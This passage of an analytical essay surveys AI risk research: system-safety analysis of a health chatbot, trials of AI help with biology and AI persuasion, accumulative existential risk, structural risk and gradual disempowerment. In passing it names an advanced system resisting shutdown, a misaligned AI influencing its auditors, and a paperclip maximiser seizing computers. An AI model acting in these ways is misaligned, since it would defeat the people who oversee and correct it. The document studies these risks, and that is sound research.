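3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action, analysts consider four ways in which it could create the hazard. The table below does this for the transfer to the nurse.
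4. **Write loss scenarios.** Analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | A patient describes chest pain and the chatbot keeps chatting |
| Somebody takes it when it does harm | The chatbot transfers so many trivial cases that urgent ones wait in the queue |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot gives twenty messages of advice before it calls the nurse |
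| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The chatbot cancels the call because the patient has stopped typing |

Some scenarios involve the model, as when a patient might describe a heart attack as "tightness after dinner" and receive accurate advice about indigestion. Others involve the organisation. Suppose the managers reward the product team for reducing transfers. The team makes the chatbot transfer only more serious cases, and costs fall. The managers never learn that some patients who were not transferred ended up in hospital, because admissions and chatbot transcripts are in separate databases. The chatbot has followed its instructions and the team has met its target, so a test of the model's medical knowledge would show nothing wrong. The analysis instead produces requirements for people. Managers must not set a target for transfers without seeing later hospital admissions, and the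 nurse must be able to make the chatbot more cautious immediately.

Shalaleh Rismani of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, presented STPA at Stanford. According to Valenzuela and Harding's account of the discussion there, the method assumes that analysts already know which losses they care about and that somebody has some control over the system. It could therefore hide losses that nobody had thought of, and it may work poorly for chatbots because their inputs and outputs are so open-ended. The night-time chatbot was easy to analyse because it had one job, but patients may also tell it about suicidal thoughts or domestic violence, which the analysts would have to anticipate. Rismani added that security methods usually suit deliberate harm better, although STPA can treat some of it as a failure of control.

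Choosing the losses is also a political matter. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) notes that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash. But people may disagree about whether it is a loss if the health service employs fewer nurses at night. This first step is therefore a natural place for public participation.

The assumption about control matters most for catastrophic risk. Analysts could list "an operator shuts the system down" as a control action and study why the operator might act too late. But they could not use the method to find out whether an advanced system would resist shutdown, which is a question for alignment research.

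STPA is also slow, and *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes the resources it requires, rather than doubt about its value, as the main constraint on its use. *An LLM-Integrated Framework* suggests that language models could help engineers draft unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. But such a tool is itself an AI system that can fail. When *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to one, the hazards included an unlogged call to the language model and a report sent out with unresolved errors.

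### Dobbe's response to the International AI Safety Report

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by Roel Dobbe of the Sociotechnical AI Systems Lab, uses system safety to criticise the *International AI Safety Report* and the field as a whole. The report, published in January 2025, is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio. Dobbe argues that the dominant discussion mistakes a model's reliability for safety. In his view, people can design safety into a whole system but never into a model alone. The health service's chatbot illustrates the difference, since it was reliable and patients still came to harm.

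Dobbe also objects to calling the harms caused by foreseeable malfunctions "unintended". A company that knows its model sometimes invents answers, and sells it for medical use anyway, can expect some patients to receive false advice. The company has decided to accept that risk, even though it does not want the outcome. Dobbe adds that technical fixes made after a model is built may be too little and too late, and that faith in ever larger models contributes to the hazards.

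His most radical claim is that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He bases this on what safety engineers call the curse of flexibility. Because software is easy to extend, designers give it more functions than anyone can foresee or test. A general-purpose model is an extreme case, since its developers cannot list its uses or, therefore, the losses it might cause.

Dobbe's argument is a strong one against certifying a model as safe for everything, but it does not show that people cannot use a general-purpose model safely. Computer chips are general-purpose too, and engineers build safe medical devices with them by limiting each device to set functions and testing those. A health service could likewise restrict its chatbot to a few tasks and analyse the whole arrangement. This approach fails when people can use the model without going through a responsible organisation. If the model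 could help one of them make a weapon, a hospital's rules for its own chatbot would offer no protection, so somebody would have to test and restrict the model itself. The argument therefore supports adding system-level analysis to the model tests that catastrophic-risk researchers favour, but not abandoning those tests.

The next edition of the report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), accepted part of the case for looking beyond the laboratory. It said that some problems with AI agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real-world use, which makes testing before release inadequate. It also found that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability were limited and lacked common standards. More realistic testing would still be much less than Dobbe wants, because it can leave out the incentives of the company that deploys the agent.

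### A laboratory trial with novices

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), which cites both Rauh's and Solaiman's work, recommended learning from fields such as aerospace and pharmaceuticals. It advised using measures that apply to real-world performance, continuing to refine them, and establishing institutions and norms for evaluation. That summer a team based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, used a randomised controlled trial, the standard test of a new drug, to study whether language models help untrained people acquire biological skills that could be misused, which is one of the main concerns of catastrophic-risk research.

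In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups worked on the same laboratory tasks for eight weeks and could use the internet. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

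| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture, one of the tasks | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. For the core sequence, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with the models either greatly reducing success or substantially increasing it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

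Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with language models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they designed after they knew the main results, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that access to the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial shows why the human-interaction layer matters. Leading models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but the trial detected little benefit for novices who had access to them. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. By the end, participants with the models considered them less helpful than they had in the second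 week.

The trial is therefore a good reason not to infer real-world danger from test scores alone. But it is weak evidence that language models are safe, because it covered only novices and mid-2025 models, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case. More capable models, or people better at using them, could produce a different result.

### Persuasion experiments

Evaluation at the human-interaction layer can also reveal more danger than a capability test would. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments involving 18,978 online conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers paid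 the human persuaders bonuses for doing well.

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching with the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and professional canvassers by about 7 pence, compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject.

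These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's average effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders or any effect on donations. The experiments also used only paid volunteers and text conversations, so they do not show how far AI could sway people who would rather not talk to it.

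The proportion of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up, a result that bears directly on false medical advice. Only a study with people can show that they fail to notice false claims, though a capability test can count them.

The work by Hackenburg and colleagues is close to the shared test Curtis and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers both had reason to study persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues mention disinformation, scams, and the possibility that a misaligned system could influence the people who audit it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, supported the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

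### Similar methods from different sources

Catastrophic-risk researchers have begun to evaluate people as well as models, but there is little sign that they got the idea from the sociotechnical literature. Hong and colleagues do not cite Weidinger, Rauh, Solaiman, Leveson or Dobbe. They follow reporting guidelines from clinical trials and build on earlier studies of whether AI helps people plan biological work or write software. Hackenburg and colleagues draw on political science and psychology when they describe earlier persuasion experiments, and they take the models' main strategy from one of their own studies. Ideas can spread without citations, so this doesn't rule out some influence. The simpler explanation is that both groups wanted to know what people would do with a model, and experiments with people are the obvious way to find out.

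Two large studies do not make this kind of evaluation normal practice. Hong and colleagues describe hands-on laboratory studies as rare, and most earlier ones as small pilots. Neither team measured the systemic layer. Hong and colleagues left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where suppliers and regulators might stop a would-be attacker. Hackenburg and colleagues discuss whether persuasive AI could shift power to wealthy campaigns or to the companies that supply the models, but their experiments cannot answer that question. They call for research on how often AI replaces other attempts to persuade people, since an advantage in one conversation is weak evidence of an effect on an election.

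Hong and colleagues also state that participants had no part in designing the trial. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, although funders had no authority over the design.

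## The hypothesis that smaller AI harms could accumulate into catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (preprint January 2024; *Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued that many separate AI harms, none of them a threat to humanity alone, could together cause a catastrophe. If so, AI ethics and catastrophic-risk researchers might be studying different stages of the same process. Persuasion experiments and laboratory trials cannot show whether harms accumulate this way, because they measure an AI system's effects on the people who use it.

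### Present AI as a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, asked how AI that already existed could make humanity's survival less likely. They used the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between sources of existential risk, such as nuclear weapons, which could destroy humanity's future directly, and risk factors, which make such a catastrophe more likely or leave people less able to respond to one. For example, a war between great powers might not threaten humanity's survival by itself, but it could push countries to develop or use biological weapons.

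Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen described two ways AI acts as a risk factor. It changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, and it affects the information people rely on. One of the causal paths they traced links social media to pandemics. Recommendation programs promote emotionally charged posts because these hold people's attention, and false claims about vaccines spread as a result. If fewer people then trust health authorities and accept vaccination, the same virus can kill more people.

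The paper combines these paths in a graph, with arrows leading from present AI to recognised sources of existential risk. Tension between states looked most important because it affects five of the six sources. Surveillance affects only one, the risk of a lasting repressive regime. However, the graph doesn't quantify the strength of its links, and one strong link could matter more than five weak ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen called such comparisons speculative at best. They also largely set aside the ways AI could reduce existential risk, so their graph cannot show whether AI increases that risk overall.

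### The decisive and accumulative hypotheses

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were mainly concerned with how AI makes other dangers worse. Kasirzadeh proposed that AI harms could cause an existential catastrophe by accumulating. She contrasted two hypotheses:

- **Decisive:** existential risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.
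- **Accumulative:** existential risk from AI comes from a series of smaller disruptions. Over time these weaken society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

The paperclip maximiser illustrates the decisive hypothesis. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor may together do irreversible damage.

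Her argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. It can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. The economy, politics and the armed forces depend on one another, so trouble in one can spread to the others.
2. AI systems cause local disruptions in all three.
3. These disruptions interact, and each can leave society less able to absorb the next.
4. Beyond some threshold, even a modest disturbance can set off failures that spread and reinforce each other.
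5. Harms that are not existential individually could therefore lead to an existential catastrophe together.

Electricity grids show how step 4 can happen. When one power station fails, others have to carry its load, and they may fail too. Surveillance could produce a slower cycle like the one in step 3. A government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

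Kasirzadeh compares the two paths in three respects:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source of disturbance | One misaligned superintelligent system | Many AI systems that cause local disruptions |
| Pattern of spread | Rapidly through almost every part of society | Through particular groups of connected institutions |
| Course of collapse | Accelerates in one direction from the start | Resilience declines gradually until a trigger causes collapse |

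On the decisive path, the system's success speeds up the disaster. A paperclip maximiser that seizes computers becomes more capable, so it can seize more of them and is harder to stop. The accumulative path does not require any single system to be superintelligent or to seek power.

### The "perfect storm MISTER" scenario

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with MISTER, a scenario set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices are part of almost everything people do. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

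| Harm | Situation in 2040 | Part in the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | AI tailors propaganda to individuals, and fabricated media make rational public debate nearly impossible | Divisive stories already in circulation hinder efforts to restore order |
| Insecurity threats | Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack infrastructure, while small laboratories design pathogens | A cyberattack on power grids starts the collapse |
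| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democratic and authoritarian governments monitor their citizens, who censor themselves | Distrust adds to the disorder |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-led blocs | Unstable financial markets crash |
| Rights infringement | AI systems invade people's privacy and single some out for discriminatory treatment | Listed as a cause, but without a separate causal link |

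The cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Previously minor faults in AI systems worsen amid this disorder and disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The earlier harms make each of these problems harder to contain.

The scenario explains how the harms could connect, but it is not evidence that they will. Its trigger, a simultaneous attack on power grids across three continents, is also much larger than the "modest perturbation" in Kasirzadeh's general argument, and it would cause enormous damage even in a healthy society. To find out how much the accumulated harms contributed, one would have to compare the effects of the same attack on societies with and without those harms.

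Cyberattacks and market instability contribute most to the hypothesized catastrophe, while discrimination, a central concern of AI ethics, contributes very little.

### When harms accumulate

Whether harms accumulate depends on how quickly society repairs the damage. In an invented example, resilience starts at its maximum of 100 points, and society collapses if it reaches zero. Each year, AI harms remove 10 points and recovery restores 6, so resilience falls by 4. A sudden shock that removes 40 points in year 0 would leave 60, and society would survive. By year 15, resilience has fallen to 40, so the same shock would cause collapse.

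If recovery can restore 10 points or more a year, the harms do not accumulate, however long they continue. Just below that level, small differences in recovery greatly affect when the shock becomes fatal. This happens in year 30 if recovery restores 8 points a year, but not until year 60 if it restores 9.

Recovery may itself weaken, because people depend on courts, schools and public services to repair damage, and the harms may affect those institutions too. Suppose society restores 6% of its remaining resilience each year, instead of a fixed 6 points:

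| Year | Resilience if recovery is 6 points | Resilience if recovery is 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 80 | 77 |
| 10 | 60 | 47 |
| 15 | 40 | 7 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

Both societies lose 4 points in the first year, so early measurements would barely distinguish them. But the second society's decline accelerates. The shock becomes fatal to it in year 12, and its resilience runs out in year 16 even without the shock.

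Weakening recovery can also create a tipping point. If society can repair an amount equal to 12% of its remaining resilience each year, it can repair 12 points a year at full strength, which is enough to offset the harms. After a shock of 10 points, it would return to full strength. After a shock of 20, it would repair only 9.6 points in the first year, too few to offset the harms, and less each year after that, so it would decline until it collapsed.

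In this calculation, reducing annual harm by a point helps as much as raising recovery by a point. To determine whether AI harms accumulate, researchers need both a record of the harms and an estimate of how fast society recovers from them. AI ethics researchers have already documented many harms, so the recovery rate most needs estimating.

### Whether a collapse would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that when past civilisations collapsed, humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

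This shows that shocks can now spread globally, but not that recovery is impossible. Societies survived the pandemic, and trade and travel resumed. Connections between countries also help them recover, since a country whose harvest fails can import food. A better reply would be that if every region failed at once, none could rescue the others. Even then, survivors might rebuild over several generations, and the catastrophe would be existential only if something permanently prevented them from doing so. The MISTER scenario ends with global dysfunction and the potential for irreversible collapse, but Kasirzadeh does not identify anything that would permanently prevent rebuilding.

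Simulations do not yet show whether a real civilisation would rebuild after a collapse. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that collapse and recover, but its results depend on the values the modellers chose as likely for how deep each collapse is and how much of the civilisation's resources return.

Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulated harms could cause a catastrophe that need not be existential. This version is easier to defend, and a fifty-year global collapse would be terrible enough to justify trying to prevent it. But it would matter less to longtermists, because most of the loss they fear comes from a permanent catastrophe.

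### Attempts to measure and model accumulation

Another objection is that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track and predict how so many disruptions will interact. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage, since real societies are complex too. She proposes monitoring for early warning signs and using computer simulations to test and refine the hypothesis. But even if the hypothesis is realistic, it could still be untestable until researchers specify what to measure, because a supporter could interpret any crisis as evidence of accumulation and any recovery as a brief pause in the decline.

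Researchers had already simulated a gradual loss of resilience. *A dynamic network model of societal complexity and resilience* (Donges, 2021) models the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's theory of why complex societies collapse. The simulated society consists of labourers, who produce energy, and administrators. It responds to outside pressures by adding administrators, and collapse becomes more likely as their share of the population grows. The model estimates the tipping point but does not include AI.

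*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) does include AI in its model, which concerns adaptive capacity, roughly the ability to cope when circumstances change. In the model, this capacity grows more slowly or shrinks when people use AI instead of exploring for themselves. Under some conditions, capacity that falls below a minimum level declines towards zero, even though a society with more capacity could remain stable with the same amount of AI. This resembles the tipping point in the 12% example, and it means that good performance today is a poor guide to how well people would cope with sudden change. However, the model covers only one kind of harm and leaves out the cyberattacks, market crashes and wars in MISTER.

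Other work offers ways to describe how harms accumulate without estimating how likely this is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) includes accumulation and compounding in a method for tracing how a feature of an AI system leads to harm in society. *Expert Assessment* (2025) maps similar paths to harm for environmental risks. For example, if farmers relied on AI for irrigation, pest control and transport, one failure could spread quickly through the food supply.

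Resilience is hard to measure because it is not one quantity. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes dividing it into separate capacities and the resources that support them, such as skills, money and social ties. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026), which extends the framework to companies, points out that resilience is always to a particular threat. A country might restore its electricity within hours but take years to rebuild trust in its elections. A realistic model would therefore need to include several recovery rates and show how failure in one area slows recovery in another.

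Evidence about what improves recovery is also limited. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists resilience measures such as plans for responding to cyberattacks and programmes that teach people to judge what they read online, but it describes current efforts as uneven and largely untested. AI could also speed up recovery, for instance by helping engineers defend computer networks, so estimates would have to include its benefits as well as its harms.

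### Resistance and adaptation

How fast society recovers also depends on what people do about the harms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises Kasirzadeh for treating society as passive. According to Jedlička, Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and leaves out the political movements, conflicts and changes of attitude that could alter its course. The paper makes the same criticism of work on gradual disempowerment.

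The criticism is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and in a footnote she asks when stabilising feedback would stop containing the damage. People in her account also resist, but their resistance to surveillance brings more surveillance, and their riots add to the chaos. She doesn't describe a protest that leads to better laws, or a trade union that wins protection for its members.

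Jedlička gives examples of people organising against new technology, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812 to the screenwriters who demanded limits on AI in 2023. Countries are also likely to respond differently. The European Union's social protections, for example, might absorb job losses that would cause a crisis elsewhere. These differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely, and societies that stayed stable might help others recover.

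But resistance does not always succeed. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in a field. The Luddites, for instance, failed. Jedlička also accepts that a government might suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that conflict over AI could become violent. In the calculation, a successful campaign for regulation would reduce the annual harm, while a civil war would increase it.

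Jedlička does not estimate which response is more likely, so the criticism shows that Kasirzadeh's scenario is incomplete, not that accumulation won't happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about feedback in general. A communications failure can prolong itself by delaying repairs, but other responses reduce the disruption. Researchers therefore have to establish the direction and strength of each effect in the system they are studying.

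### Monitoring and precaution

Kasirzadeh proposes different governance for each kind of risk. For decisive risk, she wants central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development, strict rules for developers and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she wants a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share what they find. The network would look for signs that the combined harm was approaching a dangerous threshold, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

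Kasirzadeh would combine distributed monitoring of accumulated harms with central oversight of advanced AI. The monitoring could reveal problems that no single regulator would notice. For example, if a bank supervisor, a hospital inspector and an energy regulator each recorded a few minor failures, they might discover by sharing their data that all three sectors depend on the same AI supplier. But Kasirzadeh does not say where the dangerous thresholds lie, and the network could not issue useful warnings until somebody worked them out.

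Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics takes up the comparison with banking in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025). Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks gradually reduced their cash reserves. A bank that ran short could still borrow from the others, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter regulation. The system seemed sound until reserves across all the banks were too low. Vredenburgh concludes that accidents may not give enough warning of accumulative risk. She recommends something like the stress tests that central banks now use to check whether a bank could withstand a sudden shock.

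A stress test for AI might simulate the loss of a widely used AI service for a week and measure how long hospitals, banks and government offices take to resume normal work. This would provide direct evidence about recovery from one kind of shock. It would be harder to test how people recover from years of manipulation or surveillance, because no exercise could safely reproduce them.

Vredenburgh also doubts that governments would act in time. Under the precautionary principle, a policy should be rejected if it has a sufficiently high chance of causing very serious harm, but the result depends on whether decisions are considered separately or together. Suppose a government rejects any AI system that adds more than one percentage point to the chance of disaster. It would approve a hundred systems that each added 0.1 percentage points, although their combined risk would be about 9.5% if the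 individual risks were independent.

Vredenburgh was responding to an earlier article by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who reply that the total risk must eventually cross whatever limit the principle sets. They add that a government should count the future effects of each decision, because AI becomes harder to remove as people rely on it more. Their reply is correct in theory, but it requires somebody to add up risks from many separate decisions, and they accept that it may be hard to tell when the limit has been reached. Kasirzadeh's network could help with this if somebody also had the authority to stop further deployment.

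Cappelen and colleagues also disagree with Vredenburgh about whether humanity would be safe if AI stopped improving. Their original article treated a permanent technical limit on AI as one way for humanity to survive. Vredenburgh objects that weaker systems could still cause accumulative harm. They reply that AI would not count as having reached such a limit if it could still cause extinction over hundreds of years. This makes their framework consistent, but anybody who had estimated the chance of survival by thinking only about superintelligence would now have to lower that estimate to allow for slower harms.

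### Whether the hypothesis reconciles the two communities

Kasirzadeh argues that her hypothesis challenges the separation between ethical and existential risks. As an example, she cites Hinton's 2023 remark that Gebru's concerns were less existentially serious than his own. That ranking is hard to dispute for a single biased program, but it is less obviously right for thousands of AI systems that together weaken the economy, the press and public trust.

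The hypothesis gives catastrophic-risk researchers a reason to study these systems, even if they care only about preventing extinction. It also partly answers the complaint that talk of catastrophe is a distraction, because work on manipulation or surveillance could reduce both present harm and future risk. It gives AI ethics researchers less reason to study superintelligence, since harms could accumulate into catastrophe without it.

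Kasirzadeh wants safety researchers to give accumulating harms as much attention as decisive failures. She says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis is less plausible than the decisive one. But having no reason to rank one risk above the other doesn't make them equally likely, and she doesn't estimate the probability of either. Someone could accept that accumulation is possible but still spend most of a research budget on alignment because they consider a sudden loss of control more likely.

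AI ethics researchers have a different reason for caution. If present harms matter because they could lead to catastrophe, harms that could not lead to it do not count. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all ethical risks have existential implications, and MISTER includes only those that could significantly affect whole systems. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, who spent thirty hours in custody, would count only if many such arrests undermined trust in the police and courts. A funder who used the hypothesis to choose between projects might therefore neglect harms to small groups with little political or economic influence, because their suffering would be unlikely to destabilise society.

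Kasirzadeh does not claim that present harms matter only for this reason. Her paper is about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, so it was reasonable to leave out harms that could not contribute to one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are more explicit, describing the additional existential risk as "over and above" the harm to people today. On that view, a funder would have two separate reasons to support research on face recognition. The technology harms people such as Williams, and it may also add to existential risk. The first reason would be enough even if the accumulative hypothesis were false.

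## Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

AI creates what researchers call structural risk when it changes what is sensible for each person to do, so that reasonable decisions add up to a bad outcome for society. This can happen even when the AI works as designed and everyone who uses it means well. Unlike the accumulative risk Kasirzadeh describes, structural risk need not involve a series of separate harms.

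### Accidents, misuse and structure

By 2019, people working on AI policy usually divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. In misuse, someone uses AI unethically, for example to fake a recording of a politician. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm and to one person who could have behaved better. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes the environment in which people compete, and how that environment affects people's decisions about the technology. They compared this to studying an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

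Their clearest example is nuclear deterrence. Suppose two countries keep the peace because each could retaliate after an attack. One then uses AI to analyse surveillance data and track the other's missile submarines. It may want this only for defence, but its rival can no longer be sure its missiles would survive a first strike. In a crisis, the rival has a reason to fire before it loses them, and the first country, knowing this, has a reason to fire even earlier. AI has made war more likely, even if both governments want peace and AI controls no weapons. A calmer leader on one side would not remove the pressure.

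Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. Their historical parallel is the First World War. On one account, interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, but historians still debate how much the railways mattered.

The environment can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because of pressures that better vision software would not have addressed: they feared that over-sensitive braking would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive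 who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that social scientists and historians should join the engineers, security experts and ethicists already working on AI policy. They also wanted countries to develop shared rules, since a country that acts alone may only fall behind. Both had ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre of research on existential risk. People on the existential-risk side had therefore made part of the sociotechnical case, including its concern with corporate incentives, four years before Lazar and Nelson's article.

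### Later work on structural risk

Sam Clarke of the Centre for the Governance of AI developed the idea of structural risk with Jess Whittlestone, who had co-written *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*. Their post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* separates AI risks that have structural causes, such as the Uber crash, from other risks that AI makes worse, such as nuclear war. It also warns that a category of "structural risks" would have vague boundaries. The Uber crash, for instance, was also an accident. The idea works better as a set of questions to ask about any risk than as a third category.

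The word "structural" also affects whom people blame. In a discussion of Krueger's post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that calling a risk "structural" suggests no person or organisation was in the wrong. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. This matters for any alliance with AI ethics researchers, who have tried to hold companies responsible for what they build. But a structural explanation need not excuse anybody. In the Uber case, it extends responsibility from the engineers to the managers who set their incentives and the regulators who could have changed those incentives.

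*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024; revised 2025) keeps a version of Clarke's two groups and adds harmful feedback loops. In one example, distrust of China leads the United States to restrict sales of advanced chips. China speeds up its own chip-making in response, and both countries then have more reason to hurry. Kilian traces such loops to three forces (trust, power and incentives) and maps them from individuals and companies up to states and the world. He hopes this will show where to intervene.

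He also gives the example of intelligence agencies, which collect far more data than their analysts can read. An agency might use AI to select what matters. The analysts write reports about the selected subjects, the reports go back into the system, and its next selection is narrower. Eventually it may be hard to say whether the government or the AI system sets the agency's priorities. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) similarly treats the use of AI for reasoning under uncertainty as a structural risk that could grow.

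Kilian's causal diagram shows which forces increase or reduce others, but not by how much, so it cannot show which feedback loop matters most. He proposes a Structural Risk Index and computer simulations to help with this. He also cites Lazar and Nelson as well as Weidinger's team, making his paper one of those that connect research on structural risk with the sociotechnical literature.

### Why institutions have served people

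Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply structural thinking to humanity's control over its own future. They argue that people could lose it without any sudden advance in AI and without any AI system trying to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want, although imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
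2. People keep these systems on their side deliberately, by voting or boycotting a company for example, and also because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the rest.
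6. People could therefore become unable to command resources or shape events, and eventually perhaps unable to feed themselves.

Step 2 carries most of the weight.

| System | Why it has needed people | What AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers produce goods and services, and spend their wages on what they want | Paid work, investment and buying decisions |
| Culture | Ideas and customs spread through human minds | Creating, selecting and passing on stories, news and beliefs |
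| State | Governments rely on taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers | Much of the tax base, administration, surveillance and armed force |

In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of national income and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what ordinary people want largely because ordinary people earn money by working. In culture, people have some protection because a belief that destroys everyone who holds it has nobody left to spread it. A belief that AI systems could spread by themselves would not have this limit. Kulveit and colleagues see a small, mostly harmless precedent in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their texts became training data, and later models from other companies could slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

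This can happen without anyone planning it. Krueger had already argued that companies may fall behind if they keep people involved in decisions, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Expectations can also speed up the change. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer train as translators, and the resulting shortage gives companies another reason to use AI.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, but make fewer and fewer important decisions. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, so people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is still growing.

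### A state that no longer needs its workers

A hypothetical example shows how being needed can protect people. A country taxes wages and profits at 30%, and AI then doubles its economic output but does most of the work.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Extra tax if wages rise by a fifth | 3.6 | 1.2 |
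| Wage tax lost if half the workers strike for a year | 9 (30% of revenue) | 3 (5% of revenue) |

Suppose better schools and clinics would cost 3 units a year and raise wages by a fifth. Before the change, they pay for themselves, so even a selfish government has a reason to provide them. Afterwards, they bring in only 1.2 units. The government can afford them more easily because its revenue has doubled, but it now needs another motive to provide them. Workers have also lost most of the leverage they had from striking.

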